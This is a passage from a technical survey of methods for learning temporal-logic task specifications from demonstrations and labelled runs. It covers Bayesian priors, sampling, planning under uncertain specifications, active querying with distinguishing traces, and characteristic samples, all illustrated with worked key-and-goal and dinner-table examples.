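| {k};{g} accepted, {g} rejected | 4 formulas | 23.7% | 23.7% | 52.6% |
| {g};{k};{g} rejected by mistake | ¬g U k | 8.2% | 73.6% | 18.2% |
| {k} rejected | empty | 30.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| {g};{k} rejected | empty | 44.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% |
| {g};{};{k};{g} accepted | empty | 73.6% | 8.2% | 18.2% |

The mistake misleads both learners at first, but three correct labels are enough to make the intended formula the most probable. However, the probabilistic learner can no longer guarantee a verdict. It can only compute the probability that a run is acceptable, by adding up the probabilities of the formulas that accept it. The result depends on the prior and the assumed error rate.

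### Templates and the prior

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, applied this idea to robot tasks. They limit the class to conjunctions of three kinds of clause:

- G τ, where τ is a condition that must always hold, such as keeping clear of an obstacle.
- π → F ω, which requires the agent to complete a subtask ω if the condition π holds, for example if nothing blocks the way.
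- π → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), which forbids completing ω₂ before ω₁.

The learner knows the propositions and the possible subtasks, so it only has to work out which clauses belong in the rule. The prior includes each possible clause of the first two kinds with probability 0.8. For the ordering clauses, Shah and colleagues compare three priors:

- A single chain puts all the subtasks in one fixed order.
- A set of chains fixes the order within each chain but not between chains. The prior shuffles the subtasks and starts a new chain after each one with probability 0.3.
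- A forest arranges the subtasks in trees, and each subtask must come before everything below it in its tree.

A prior can exclude the true rule. In one test, three places have a fixed order and two others do not, so the single-chain prior gives the true rule a probability of zero, which no number of demonstrations could change.

### A likelihood that favours specific formulas

Because demonstrations are usually all positive, Shah and colleagues use a likelihood that favors stricter formulas. A formula with N clauses has 2^N possible combinations of true and false clauses, and only one of them makes the whole formula true. If all combinations are equally likely, a run satisfies the formula by chance with probability 1/2^N. A demonstration that satisfies it therefore gets a likelihood proportional to 2^N. Each extra clause that fits doubles the likelihood of every demonstration.

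Suppose the subtasks are the key and the goal, both always possible, and the prior is the set of chains. The person demonstrates {k};{g} several times. The table gives the posterior and omits formulas that the run violates.

| Demonstrations | F k ∧ F g ∧ (¬g U k) | F k ∧ F g | All other formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.3% | 23.7% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 95.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |

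This likelihood, like Göbl's description-length score, misleads the learner if the person always takes the shortest route and the key happens to lie on it.

Göbl counts the runs that a formula accepts, whereas Shah and colleagues count clauses, which is quicker but depends on how the formula is written. For example, F k ∧ (¬g U k) accepts exactly the same runs as ¬g U k, because ¬g U k entails F k, but the longer formula gets twice the likelihood for each demonstration. Similarly, a chain of four subtasks contributes six ordering clauses, one for each pair, although three of them imply the rest.

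The original method used only accepted runs. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) adds rejected runs, including some that the robot performed to ask its teacher for a verdict. For a formula with N clauses, 2^N − 1 of the 2^N combinations violate it, so a rejected run that violates the formula gets a likelihood proportional to 2^N / (2^N − 1). This ratio is 2 for one clause, 1.33 for two and 1.14 for three. A rejected run mainly lowers the probability of formulas that accept it, but it also slightly favours shorter formulas among those that reject it.

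Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, also learn from both kinds of label. They applied the method to combat-flying exercises with many friendly and hostile aircraft and report that its verdicts agreed well with those of an expert acting as mission commander.

### Sampling and what it can miss

Even this restricted class contains about 202 million combinations of clauses when there are eight subtasks, one condition to maintain and the set-of-chains prior. Shah and colleagues approximate the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling. The program moves from formula to formula by random changes, accepting or rejecting each change so that in the long run it visits each formula in proportion to its posterior probability. They take 10,000 samples and estimate each formula's probability as its share of them.

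This keeps the computation manageable, but 10,000 samples can reach at most 0.005% of the 202 million combinations. A formula that the program never visits gets a probability of zero, even if it fits every demonstration and would therefore be in a complete version space.

Shah and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that visits places and avoids threats. When the agent had to visit four places in a fixed order, a likelihood based on the number of clauses recovered the rule better than one that treats all fitting formulas alike. The second likelihood favoured simple formulas that described little of the task. In a harder test, the agent had to visit five places, only three of them in order, and the true rule was among the five most probable formulas once the learner had ten or more demonstrations. Inference took 10 minutes on average with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes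 with 50. An earlier learner that searches formulas in order of length took 33 minutes to find a formula with three clauses and had not found one with five after 24 hours.

They then collected 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. The people placed up to eight pieces without touching a centrepiece, and in some layouts they had to stack the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. The true rule has 12 clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the order of the stack. The set-of-chains prior led to the true rule in every case. The forest prior led to formulas with extra orderings. With all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula also required the fork to be placed before the spoon, although four demonstrations violate this.

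A version space would have eliminated that formula at the first violation. Shah and colleagues intended a milder penalty, in which one violating demonstration cancels four satisfying ones. The true rule should still have won by a wide margin. It gets 12 doublings from each of 71 demonstrations, a total of 852. The longer formula has 13 clauses and gets 13 doublings from each satisfying demonstration, but its four violations cancel 16 of the 67, leaving 51 × 13 = 663. The sampling may have missed the true rule, or the program may have penalised violations less than the paper describes.

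The headline result, a similarity of over 90% to the true rule, also needs care, because the score doesn't reflect how serious an error is. Shah and colleagues divide the number of clauses that two formulas share by the number that appear in either. Adding the fork-before-spoon clause to the true rule gives 12/13, or 92%, and leaving out one of the three stacking clauses gives 11/12, also 92%. The extra clause only makes the robot follow an unnecessary order, but leaving out a stacking clause may let it put the bowl under the plate.

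### Accepting a share of errors

A learner can also tolerate wrong labels without using probabilities. Raha and colleagues define a formula's loss as the share of traces it misclassifies. For noisy data, their learner returns the smallest formula it finds whose loss is at most a chosen threshold.

In the earlier example, the learner's answer depends on the threshold. After five labels, one of them wrong, F(k ∧ F g) and ¬g U k each misclassify one trace. With a threshold of 20%, a learner that prefers small formulas returns ¬g U k. After the sixth label, ¬g U k misclassifies two of the six traces, and F(k ∧ F g) is the only formula left within the threshold. If the threshold were raised to a third, the learner would return ¬g U k again.

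Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, deal with a different kind of error, in which the record of a run may be wrong because a sensor missed an event or reported one that did not occur. They assume that the true trace differs from the recorded one in at most a given number of yes-or-no facts. A formula fits a recorded trace if it gives the right verdict on at least one trace within that distance, and the learner is allowed to misclassify a chosen share of the records.

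If one fact per trace may be wrong in the key-and-goal example, the rejected trace {g} might really have been {} or {k,g}. F g then fits the sample again, because it rejects {}. G(k → F g) still does not fit, because it accepts all three traces. Allowing for faulty records therefore makes more formulas consistent with the sample.

Fahim and colleagues return one smallest formula rather than keeping this set or weighting its members. A solver finds the formula by trading off the labels it satisfies. In one test, the true rule was that when a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. For three of four kinds of sensor error, the learner returned G(AC → Occ), meaning the air conditioning is on only when the room is occupied. This reverses the rule's direction and leaves out the heat. In a second test with six common patterns, the learner recovered parts of the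 temporal structure in five. None of the ten answers was equivalent to the true rule, though they were often closer to it than those of a learner that allows only for wrong labels. The researchers call their results preliminary.

### Four ways to satisfy a distribution

An agent with a distribution over formulas still has to decide which runs to aim for. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) defines four criteria for this decision. Let s(w, φ) be 1 if the run w satisfies φ and −1 if it does not.

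| Criterion | Reward for a run w |
|---|---|
| Most likely | s(w, φ*), where φ* is the most probable formula |
| Maximum coverage | Σ s(w, φ) over all formulas φ |
| Minimum regret | Σ P(φ) s(w, φ) over all formulas φ |
| Chance constrained | Σ P(φ) s(w, φ) over the most probable formulas, added in order until their probabilities total at least 1 − δ |

Under the "most likely" criterion, the agent plans only for φ*, the most probable formula, so this amounts to choosing a single formula. Under maximum coverage, the agent satisfies as many formulas as it can, regardless of their probabilities. This suits a set of rules from several experts and is the same as minimum-violation planning with equal rewards.

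Under minimum regret, a run's reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is the total probability of the formulas it satisfies. The agent therefore looks for the run most likely to be acceptable. Under the chance-constrained criterion, it does the same after dropping improbable formulas, and δ is the probability it can ignore.

In Shah and colleagues' example, an agent must avoid a place T0 and reach a place W2. There is a 0.7 probability that this is the whole rule and a 0.3 probability that the agent must also visit W1 before W2.

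| Run | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1, then W2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| W2 only | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| T0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −0.7 |

Under minimum regret, going directly to W2 earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the agent does better by visiting W1 first. Under "most likely", or with δ = 0.3, the agent has no reason to visit W1 first.

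The agent may also value later rewards less. In their simulations, Shah and colleagues multiply a reward by 0.95 for each step before it arrives. The detour through W1 adds one step, so it is worthwhile only if 0.95 is more than 2p − 1, where p is now the probability that W2 alone is enough. If p is above 97.5%, the agent skips W1. Very unlikely formulas can therefore no longer block a plan, as they could under the unanimity rule.

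The criteria differ most when no run satisfies every formula. In another of Shah and colleagues' simulations, one formula requires visiting W1 and avoiding W2 (probability 0.05), another requires visiting W0 and avoiding W2 (0.15), and a third requires visiting W2 (0.8). All three forbid T0. An agent that visits W0 and W1 satisfies two of the three formulas, so maximum coverage favors this run, although it is wrong with probability 0.8. Under minimum regret, this run's reward is −0.6, while going to W2 earns 0.6.

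In a third simulation, the formulas ask for W0, W1 and W2 with probabilities 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35, and one run can satisfy all of them. Trained agents behaved as the definitions predict:

- Under "most likely", the agent always visited W0 but not always the others.
- Under maximum coverage and minimum regret, it visited all three places.
- Under the chance-constrained criterion with δ = 0.3, it always visited W0 and W2. The formula for W1 had been dropped, because the other two reach a total of 0.75.

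### One decision process for all the formulas

Standard planning and reinforcement-learning methods need a Markov decision process, in which the reward depends only on the current state. Whether a run satisfies a temporal formula depends on its history, so Shah and colleagues add the relevant history to the state. After each step, they rewrite every formula to state only what remains to be done. Once the agent has visited W1, for example, "avoid T0 and visit W1 before W2" becomes "avoid T0 and visit W2".

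In the example with T0 and W2, the shorter formula can be in three states and the longer one in four, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 combinations. The program follows every possible step from the beginning and finds that only five of these combinations can occur.

| So far | Shorter formula | Longer formula | Reward under minimum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | reach W2 | reach W1, then W2 | 0 |
| W1 | reach W2 | reach W2 | 0 |
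| W1, then W2 | satisfied | satisfied | 1 |
| W2 without W1 | satisfied | violated | 0.4 |
| T0 before W2 | violated | violated | −1 |

Most of the other seven combinations are contradictory. For instance, the longer formula entails the shorter one, so it cannot be satisfied while the shorter one is violated. The planner then pairs each of the five states with each state of the environment.

Each additional formula can multiply the number of states, so 25 unrelated formulas with three states each would give 3^25, or about 847 billion, states. The actual number can be far smaller because formulas that fit the same demonstrations tend to share most of their clauses.

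### The dinner-table robot

Shah and colleagues tested the criteria on the dinner-table task with a distribution learned from 30 demonstrations. They chose this distribution because it left the most uncertainty about the true rule. It contained 25 formulas, and the true rule was the fourth most probable.

The 25 formulas gave 3,025 combined states. The environment had 256 states, since each of the eight pieces is either in place or not. The decision process therefore had 774,400 states. The agent learned by trial and error in simulation, where each attempt to place a piece succeeded 80% of the time. What happens to a piece does not depend on the formulas, so the program could use each attempt to update its estimates for all 3,025 combined states at once. This made learning faster and more consistent.

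For each criterion they ran 20 trials on a robot arm and 20,000 in simulation.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Combined states | Violations on the robot | Violations in simulation | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
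| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints, and the robot that followed it failed about half the time, as one would expect if it chose the order of two pieces at random.

Adding two more formulas reduced the simulated failures from about 50% to 0.07%. The true rule ranked fourth, so it was not among these three formulas. The agent succeeded because it tried to satisfy all three, and together they contained the missing constraint. Using all 25 formulas instead of four required almost seven times as many combined states, and the difference between five and three failures in 20,000 is too small to mean much.

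Caution also made the robot less flexible. The true rule allows 6,720 orders of placing the eight pieces, but the agent that considered all 25 formulas used only 1,962 in 20,000 trials because it avoided orders that violated even improbable formulas. That makes little difference when setting a dinner table but could matter where the robot has to work around obstacles or people.

These results come from a single learned distribution, which happened to include the missing constraint. If sampling had produced only formulas without it, none of the four criteria would have constrained the order.

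## Asking questions that shrink the set

Planning for several formulas at once makes an agent take detours and leaves it fewer ways to do the task. If the person is still available, the learner can instead show them another run and ask whether it is acceptable. The question helps only if the remaining formulas disagree about that run, because otherwise the learner can already predict the answer.

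### Which run to ask about

After the two original labels, four key-and-goal formulas remain. Two further runs are enough to tell them apart.

| Formula | {g};{k} | {k} |
|---|---|---|
| F k | accepts | accepts |
| F k ∧ F g | accepts | rejects |
| F(k ∧ F g) | rejects | rejects |
| ¬g U k | rejects | accepts |

Each of the four formulas gives a different pair of verdicts on the two runs, so the person's answers identify the intended formula. The learner would learn less from other runs. All four formulas accept {k};{};{g}, so labeling it eliminates none of them. Only ¬g U k rejects {g};{k};{g}, so if the person accepts that run, three formulas remain.

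One yes-or-no answer can at best halve the set, so ten questions can separate at most 2^10 = 1,024 formulas. How close a learner comes to this limit depends on the runs it can show. For the 1,000 formulas that each require a visit to a different room, a learner that can only show runs to a single room may need 999 questions. If it can show a run through 500 of the rooms, the first answer eliminates half of the formulas, and ten questions are enough.

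### Finding a trace on which two formulas disagree

With millions of formulas left, looking for the run that best divides them all is expensive. Roy and Huang compare only two formulas at a time and look for a distinguishing trace, which one accepts and the other rejects. Their method, formula progression, is the rewriting that Shah and colleagues use for planning. After each step of a trace, these rules give what the rest of the trace must satisfy:

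- A proposition becomes "true" if it holds at the step just read and "false" otherwise.
- For φ ∧ ψ and φ ∨ ψ, the method rewrites each part separately.
- X φ becomes φ, together with the requirement that the trace has another step.
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ, where φ′ is the result of rewriting φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ φ U ψ).

Each formula also has an end value, which is true if the formula is satisfied when the trace stops here and false otherwise. The end value of F g is false, for example, because there are no more steps in which g could occur. The search starts from the two formulas and tries every possible next step, then every possible step after that, until the end values differ. Since it tries shorter traces first, it finds a shortest distinguishing trace.

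With k and g, there are four possible steps: {}, {k}, {g} and {k,g}. The search finds a difference between F k ∧ F g and F(k ∧ F g) after two steps.

| Trace so far | What remains of F k ∧ F g | What remains of F(k ∧ F g) | End values |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | F k ∧ F g | F(k ∧ F g) | false, false |
| {g} | F k | F(k ∧ F g) | false, false |
| {g};{k} | true | F g ∨ F(k ∧ F g) | true, false |

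If two formulas are equivalent, the search runs out of new pairs without finding a difference. For example, ¬g U k is equivalent to the longer formula F k ∧ (¬g U k). An idle step changes neither formula. A step with k makes both true, and a step with g alone makes both false. No step leads to a new pair of different formulas, so no trace can separate them. The learner discards the rival without asking the person anything.

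The search always ends because the rewritten formulas are built from parts of the original ones, so only finitely many pairs are possible. That number can be doubly exponential in the size of the formulas, but most searches are short. Roy and Huang's program first checks a pool of short traces, which for three propositions contains every trace of up to four steps, and starts the step-by-step search only if none of them distinguishes the formulas. In a known environment, the search also tracks the environment's state and follows only the steps that can happen there, so the person never has to judge an impossible run.

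### The procedure

Roy and Huang's learner works with one hypothesis but keeps the other consistent formulas as rivals:

1. Ask the person to label some initial traces.
2. List the formulas of the smallest size and keep those that fit the labels. If none fits, go on to the next size.
3. If there is no hypothesis yet, choose a smallest consistent formula. At this point the learner may also ask for a hint in ordinary language.
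4. Put the rivals in some order and select either all of them or only the first few.
5. Take the next selected rival and search for a trace that distinguishes it from the hypothesis. If there is none, discard the rival and repeat this step.
6. If there is such a trace, ask the person to label it. If the label contradicts the hypothesis, the rival becomes the new hypothesis.
7. Remove every formula that the label contradicts, and return to step 4.
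8. When a whole round passes without a question, add the consistent formulas of the next size and return to step 4. After the last size, test the hypothesis on fresh random traces and return it.

Suppose the person means F(k ∧ F g) and has given the two original labels. The learner starts with F k, the only consistent formula of size 2. At size 3, it adds ¬g U k and finds that {g};{k} separates the two. The person rejects this run, which eliminates F k and makes ¬g U k the hypothesis. At size 5, F(k ∧ F g) fits all three labels, but F k ∧ F g does not. The learner asks about {k}, the person rejects it, and F(k ∧ F g) is the only formula left. These are the two questions in the first table, and the learner would ask the same two if the person had meant any of the other three formulas.

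### Why the questions come to an end

Roy and Huang prove that the procedure finds the intended formula after a limited number of questions if the class contains that formula, every label is correct, and the learner compares its hypothesis with all rival formulas. Let N be the number of formulas in the class, counting equivalent formulas as one.

1. Every label agrees with the intended formula, so no label eliminates that formula's group.
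2. The learner asks only about traces on which the hypothesis and a rival disagree. Either answer contradicts one of the two, along with everything equivalent to it. Each question therefore eliminates at least one group.
3. Discarding an equivalent rival eliminates no group, because the hypothesis still represents it.
4. At least one group always remains, so the learner asks at most N − 1 questions after the initial traces.
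5. The learner stops only when every remaining formula is equivalent to its hypothesis. The intended formula's group is still there, so the hypothesis must belong to it.

For the four remaining key-and-goal formulas, the bound is three questions, and the learner needed two. The bound can be exact, as in the 1,000-room example, where a learner using single-room runs may have to ask all 999 questions. Formulas count as equivalent in an environment if they agree on every run that can happen there, which makes N smaller.

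### How many questions the learner needed

The bound would allow millions of questions for the largest classes that Roy and Huang tested, but their learner needed very few. They tested 36 intended formulas, 20 of them on arbitrary traces over three propositions, with sizes from 2 to 7. The other 16 were tested on traces from four simulated environments: an office, Taxi, and two layouts of DoorKey, in which an agent needs a key to open a door. A program stood in for the person and labelled each trace by evaluating the intended formula. Each run started with ten random traces, and each formula was run with five random seeds, giving 100 runs on arbitrary traces and 80 in environments.

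The experiments covered two versions of the learner, one that compared its hypothesis with every rival and one that compared it with only the first three in each round. They also covered four ways of ordering the rivals. The average label counts in the table include the initial traces.

| Order of rivals | All rivals, free traces | Three rivals, free traces | All rivals, environments | Three rivals, environments |
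|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest first | 100 of 100; 16.2 labels | 92 of 100; 15.5 | 80 of 80; 12.5 labels | 40 of 80; 8.7 |
| most similar verdicts first | 100 of 100; 15.9 | 64 of 100; 13.5 | 80 of 80; 12.2 | 40 of 80; 8.6 |
| least similar verdicts first | 100 of 100; 16.1 | 100 of 100; 16.1 | 80 of 80; 12.5 | 41 of 80; 9.5 |
| most even split first | 100 of 100; 15.7 | 100 of 100; 15.7 | 80 of 80; 12.4 | 64 of 80; 10.6 |

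The learner that compared all rivals identified every formula, as expected from the proof. For intended formulas of size 7, it used an average of 20.9 labels to choose among 3.9 million candidates. Halving the candidates with every answer would take about 22 labels, or fewer after merging equivalent formulas. Asking about the first disagreement found therefore seems to work about as well as trying to halve the set. The order designed to split the set evenly used only 0.5 fewer questions on free traces.

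The environment figures probably understate the number of questions. Some runs there ended with only five labels in total, although the learner started with ten traces, probably because identical initial traces counted once. If so, the learner asked more than the 2.5 questions found by subtracting 10 from 12.5.

If a learner compares the hypothesis with only three rivals and all three are equivalent to it, the learner asks no question that round and moves on, even though other rivals remain. Putting the most similar rivals first makes this more likely, because rewritings of the hypothesis have the verdicts most similar to its own. The problem is worse in environments, where formulas that differ in general may agree on every possible run. In the office, the agent always starts in an unmarked cell, so any formula that requires it to start in a marked one is equivalent to "false". The learner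 that checked every rival discarded about 300 equivalent ones per environment run, far more than on free traces.

These extra comparisons require no more questions, and they took so little computing time that the average run was hardly longer. Comparing all rivals added at most 2.5 labels on free traces and 3.8 in environments, so there is little reason to stop at three while the whole list fits in memory.

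### Why random testing misses the errors

A learner that stops early might catch its mistakes by testing its formula on 60 fresh random traces. If the formula classifies all of them correctly, its error rate on such traces is at most 5%, with 95% confidence.

On free traces, 60 random tests exposed all 44 wrong hypotheses that the three-rival learner had returned. In environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong hypotheses, and 300 tests exposed 21. Every wrong hypothesis that passed had an estimated error of 0.2% or less, so the guarantee held. With an error of 0.2%, 60 random runs have only about an 11% chance of including one that shows the mistake.

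Random actions rarely take an agent to the coffee machine and then to the office, so random runs rarely show what happens afterwards. An agent that plans for the wrong formula may produce such a run directly. Searching for a distinguishing trace finds these runs however improbable they are, as long as the learner still has a rival formula to compare.

### Hints that help and hints that mislead

Labels do not include the reason a run is unacceptable. Roy and Huang therefore let the learner ask questions in ordinary language, such as whether something required is missing. If the answer is yes, the learner can ask which event is missing and when it should happen. In their delivery example, the hint "every pickup must be followed by a delivery" reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16.

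The learner can use a hint to decide which rival formulas to compare first or to exclude those that do not match it. Excluding formulas of the wrong general type reduced the average number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 on free traces and from 12.5 to 10.5 in environments. Reordering alone saved almost no labels when the learner compared all the rivals.

The two uses differ much more when the hint is wrong. With reordering, the learner still identified every formula, but with exclusion it succeeded in 74 of 100 runs on free traces and 43 of 80 in environments. A wrong hint about a specific requirement reduced exclusion's success on free traces to 58 of 100. For at least one formula, G F a, the failure was harmless because the returned formula differed from it only on the empty trace.

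In the key-and-goal example, excluding formulas that violate a hint leads to the wrong answer. Suppose the person means F(k ∧ F g) but says that the agent must not reach the goal before it has the key. This hint is inaccurate, because they would accept {g};{k};{g}. A learner that keeps only formulas satisfying the hint is left with ¬g U k, which fits the two original labels. Because only one formula is left, the learner returns it without asking anything. It would widen its search only if no formula were left.

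Programs supplied these hints too, already translated into formulas. Roy and Huang didn't test whether people give accurate hints or whether a language model translates them correctly. Until someone does, it is safer to use hints only to rank the competing formulas.

### What the results leave open

These experiments used no human labellers, and every label was correct. A person who mislabels one run in twenty has a 44% chance of labelling 16 runs without a mistake, and a single mistake can permanently eliminate the intended formula.

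Roy and Huang also set the size limit one above the size of the intended formula, which a real learner would not know. If the class is too narrow, good questions can lead the learner to settle on a wrong formula. A person who means F(k ∧ X g), which is not among the six, rejects {g};{k} and {k}, and the learner returns F(k ∧ F g). It never asks about {k};{};{g}, because no remaining formulas differ on it.

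### Keeping only a few candidates

A learner can ask useful questions without the whole version space. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) describes LtlTalk, a system for instructing a simulated robot that collects coloured objects. The user types a command, such as "take one red item from (7,4)", and demonstrates it once. LtlTalk then uses a solver to generate five candidate formulas of limited size that fit the demonstration, preferring short ones whose operators and propositions match the words of the command.

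To learn more from one demonstration, LtlTalk assumes that people do not do more than they need to, so it treats every shorter beginning of the demonstrated run as rejected. If someone demonstrates {k};{g}, the system infers that {k} is unacceptable, which rules out F k and ¬g U k without asking the user a question. It also assumes that someone who picks up two objects would not have been satisfied with one. The inference fails if a person who only wanted the key happens to walk on to the goal.

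LtlTalk then takes the two best-ranked candidates and builds a small world and a short run on which they disagree. For the red item, it shows the robot picking up a green triangle at (7,4), the only item in the world. When the user rejects this, LtlTalk eliminates any formula that allows items of every colour. Because it can change the world as well as the run, it can separate formulas that agree on every run in the original world. Roy and Huang's learner cannot do this in a fixed environment such as Taxi.

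Gavran and colleagues tested ten tasks five times each. LtlTalk found the intended formula in 38 of the 50 runs, with an average of 2.4 questions and 9.6 seconds of waiting. That formula was the system's first choice in only 15 runs but was among the five candidates in 38, so the questions identified it whenever it was on the list. The system succeeded in only 9 runs without the words of the command to guide the search, and in 16 without the assumption about shorter beginnings.

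Two tasks failed every time because they needed formulas of size 5 and the limit was 4. Raising the limit solved one of them. In the other, the user wanted one item from each of two places in either order, but LtlTalk returned a formula that required the demonstrated order. This is the difference between F k ∧ F g and F(k ∧ F g), which LtlTalk missed because none of its five candidates left the order open. A second demonstration fixed this. A full version space would have contained both formulas and led the learner to ask about the reverse order.

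### Asking where the belief is most divided

A learner that gives each formula a probability can ask about the run it is least sure of. Shah and colleagues use this rule in their interactive training method. The robot starts from two demonstrations, then performs runs for a teacher to judge, choosing a run whose probability of being acceptable is as close as possible to 50%.

In their example, a robot must put a bowl on a table and keep the fork off it. The robot gives a probability of 0.3 to a formula that also requires a plate before the bowl, and 0.7 to one that does not. Both formulas accept a run with the plate and then the bowl, and both reject a run with the fork, so showing the teacher either run would not help the robot tell the formulas apart. The robot places only the bowl, because the teacher's verdict will show whether the plate is required. If the four key-and-goal formulas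 had equal probabilities, the same rule would choose {g};{k} or {k}, each accepted by two formulas, over {g};{k};{g}, accepted by three.

In simulations with up to six questions, the robot's beliefs were closer to the true formula than those of a robot that performed random actions for the teacher to judge, or one that received the same number of extra demonstrations. The extra demonstrations made the robot about as confident as the questions did, but less accurate. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations led it to favour formulas with too many requirements. A robot that asks questions can discover an unnecessary requirement by violating it on purpose and having the teacher judge the result.

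In another test of the method, 27 people taught a robot to set a table by giving two demonstrations and answering three questions. The robot made no mistakes in the three final runs that each person watched. However, it ranked the true formula as most probable for only 14 of 21 people on one task and 2 of 6 on a second task with optional objects. The robot could still succeed because it planned for all the candidate formulas, weighted by probability. A few questions may therefore be enough for an agent to act well even when they don't identify the rule.

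### When finitely many examples can single out a formula

Without a limit on formula size, a learner that keeps every consistent formula can finish only if some finite sample singles out the intended formula. Ten Cate and colleagues call such a sample a unique characterisation. To be certain of the formula, any learner needs at least as many labels as the smallest such sample contains.

The table lists the six maximal sets of operators that have unique characterisations over finite traces. Some of the sets also allow the constants "true" and "false".

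| Operators | What the formulas amount to |
|---|---|
| X, XF, ∧ | conjunctions of paths |
| F, ∨ | disjunctions of propositions and formulas such as F k |
| F, ¬ | a proposition or its negation, alone or after F, G, FG or GF |
| X, F, XF | a proposition that must hold at, or at some time after, a fixed step |
| X, ¬ | a condition on one proposition at a fixed step |
| XF, ¬ | a condition on one proposition at some or all steps after a fixed point |

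Only the set with ∧ can combine two requirements, such as visiting the key and the goal. Its characterisation starts with one accepted trace, in which every proposition holds at each of n + 1 steps, where n is how deeply the intended formula nests its temporal operators. For XF(k ∧ XF g), this trace would be {k,g};{k,g};{k,g}. Deeper formulas reject it, so the person's single answer leaves only finitely many candidates, as a size limit would. One further trace is then enough to exclude each rival.

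The sample may still be too large to be practical, but for paths with X and XF, a sample of polynomial size is enough. Fortin and colleagues show that a learner that knows the size of the intended path can find it in polynomial time by asking for labels. This guarantee is much stronger than a bound that grows with the number of formulas. For conjunctions of XF paths, however, some formulas have no characterisation of polynomial size, so no choice of questions can make the learner efficient in every case.

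With a size limit, a small sample can separate F(k ∧ g) from rivals such as F(k ∧ F g), F(k ∧ F(g ∧ F k)) and so on. Fortin and colleagues show that three traces are enough among path formulas built from X and F with size at most n. The accepted traces are {k,g} and {};{k,g}, and the rejected trace alternates {k} and {g} n times. The rejected trace satisfies every rival within the size limit but never has k and g together. Its length grows with n, so a higher limit means a longer trace for the person to read.

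Richer kinds of example can remove the need for a limit. Ten Cate and colleagues separate F k from every version of it that sets a deadline, using a run in which k first holds after infinitely many idle steps. Nobody can observe such a run, but the schematic example "any number of idle steps, then the key" gives the same information.

A learner that returns only one formula can find the right one from a sample that other formulas also fit. Ten Cate and colleagues use an argument that E. M. Gold developed in 1967 to show that, for a suitable learner over finite traces, every LTL formula has a characteristic sample. Given this sample, the learner returns the right formula, and adding more correctly labeled examples never changes its answer. For example, if the learner lists all formulas in a fixed order and returns the first that fits, the sample needs to exclude only the wrong formulas that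 come earlier in the list.

For a learner that lists formulas over k and g by size, three labels characterise F k in this way: the traces {k} and {};{k} are accepted, and {} is rejected. No other formula of size 1 or 2 fits these labels. The formula k ∨ X k also fits, but it is larger, so the learner returns F k. A learner that keeps the whole set would still have k ∨ X k and infinitely many other formulas besides F k. The single-formula learner has the right answer after three labels, but the labels don't confirm it, since they would also be correct if the person had meant k ∨ X k.
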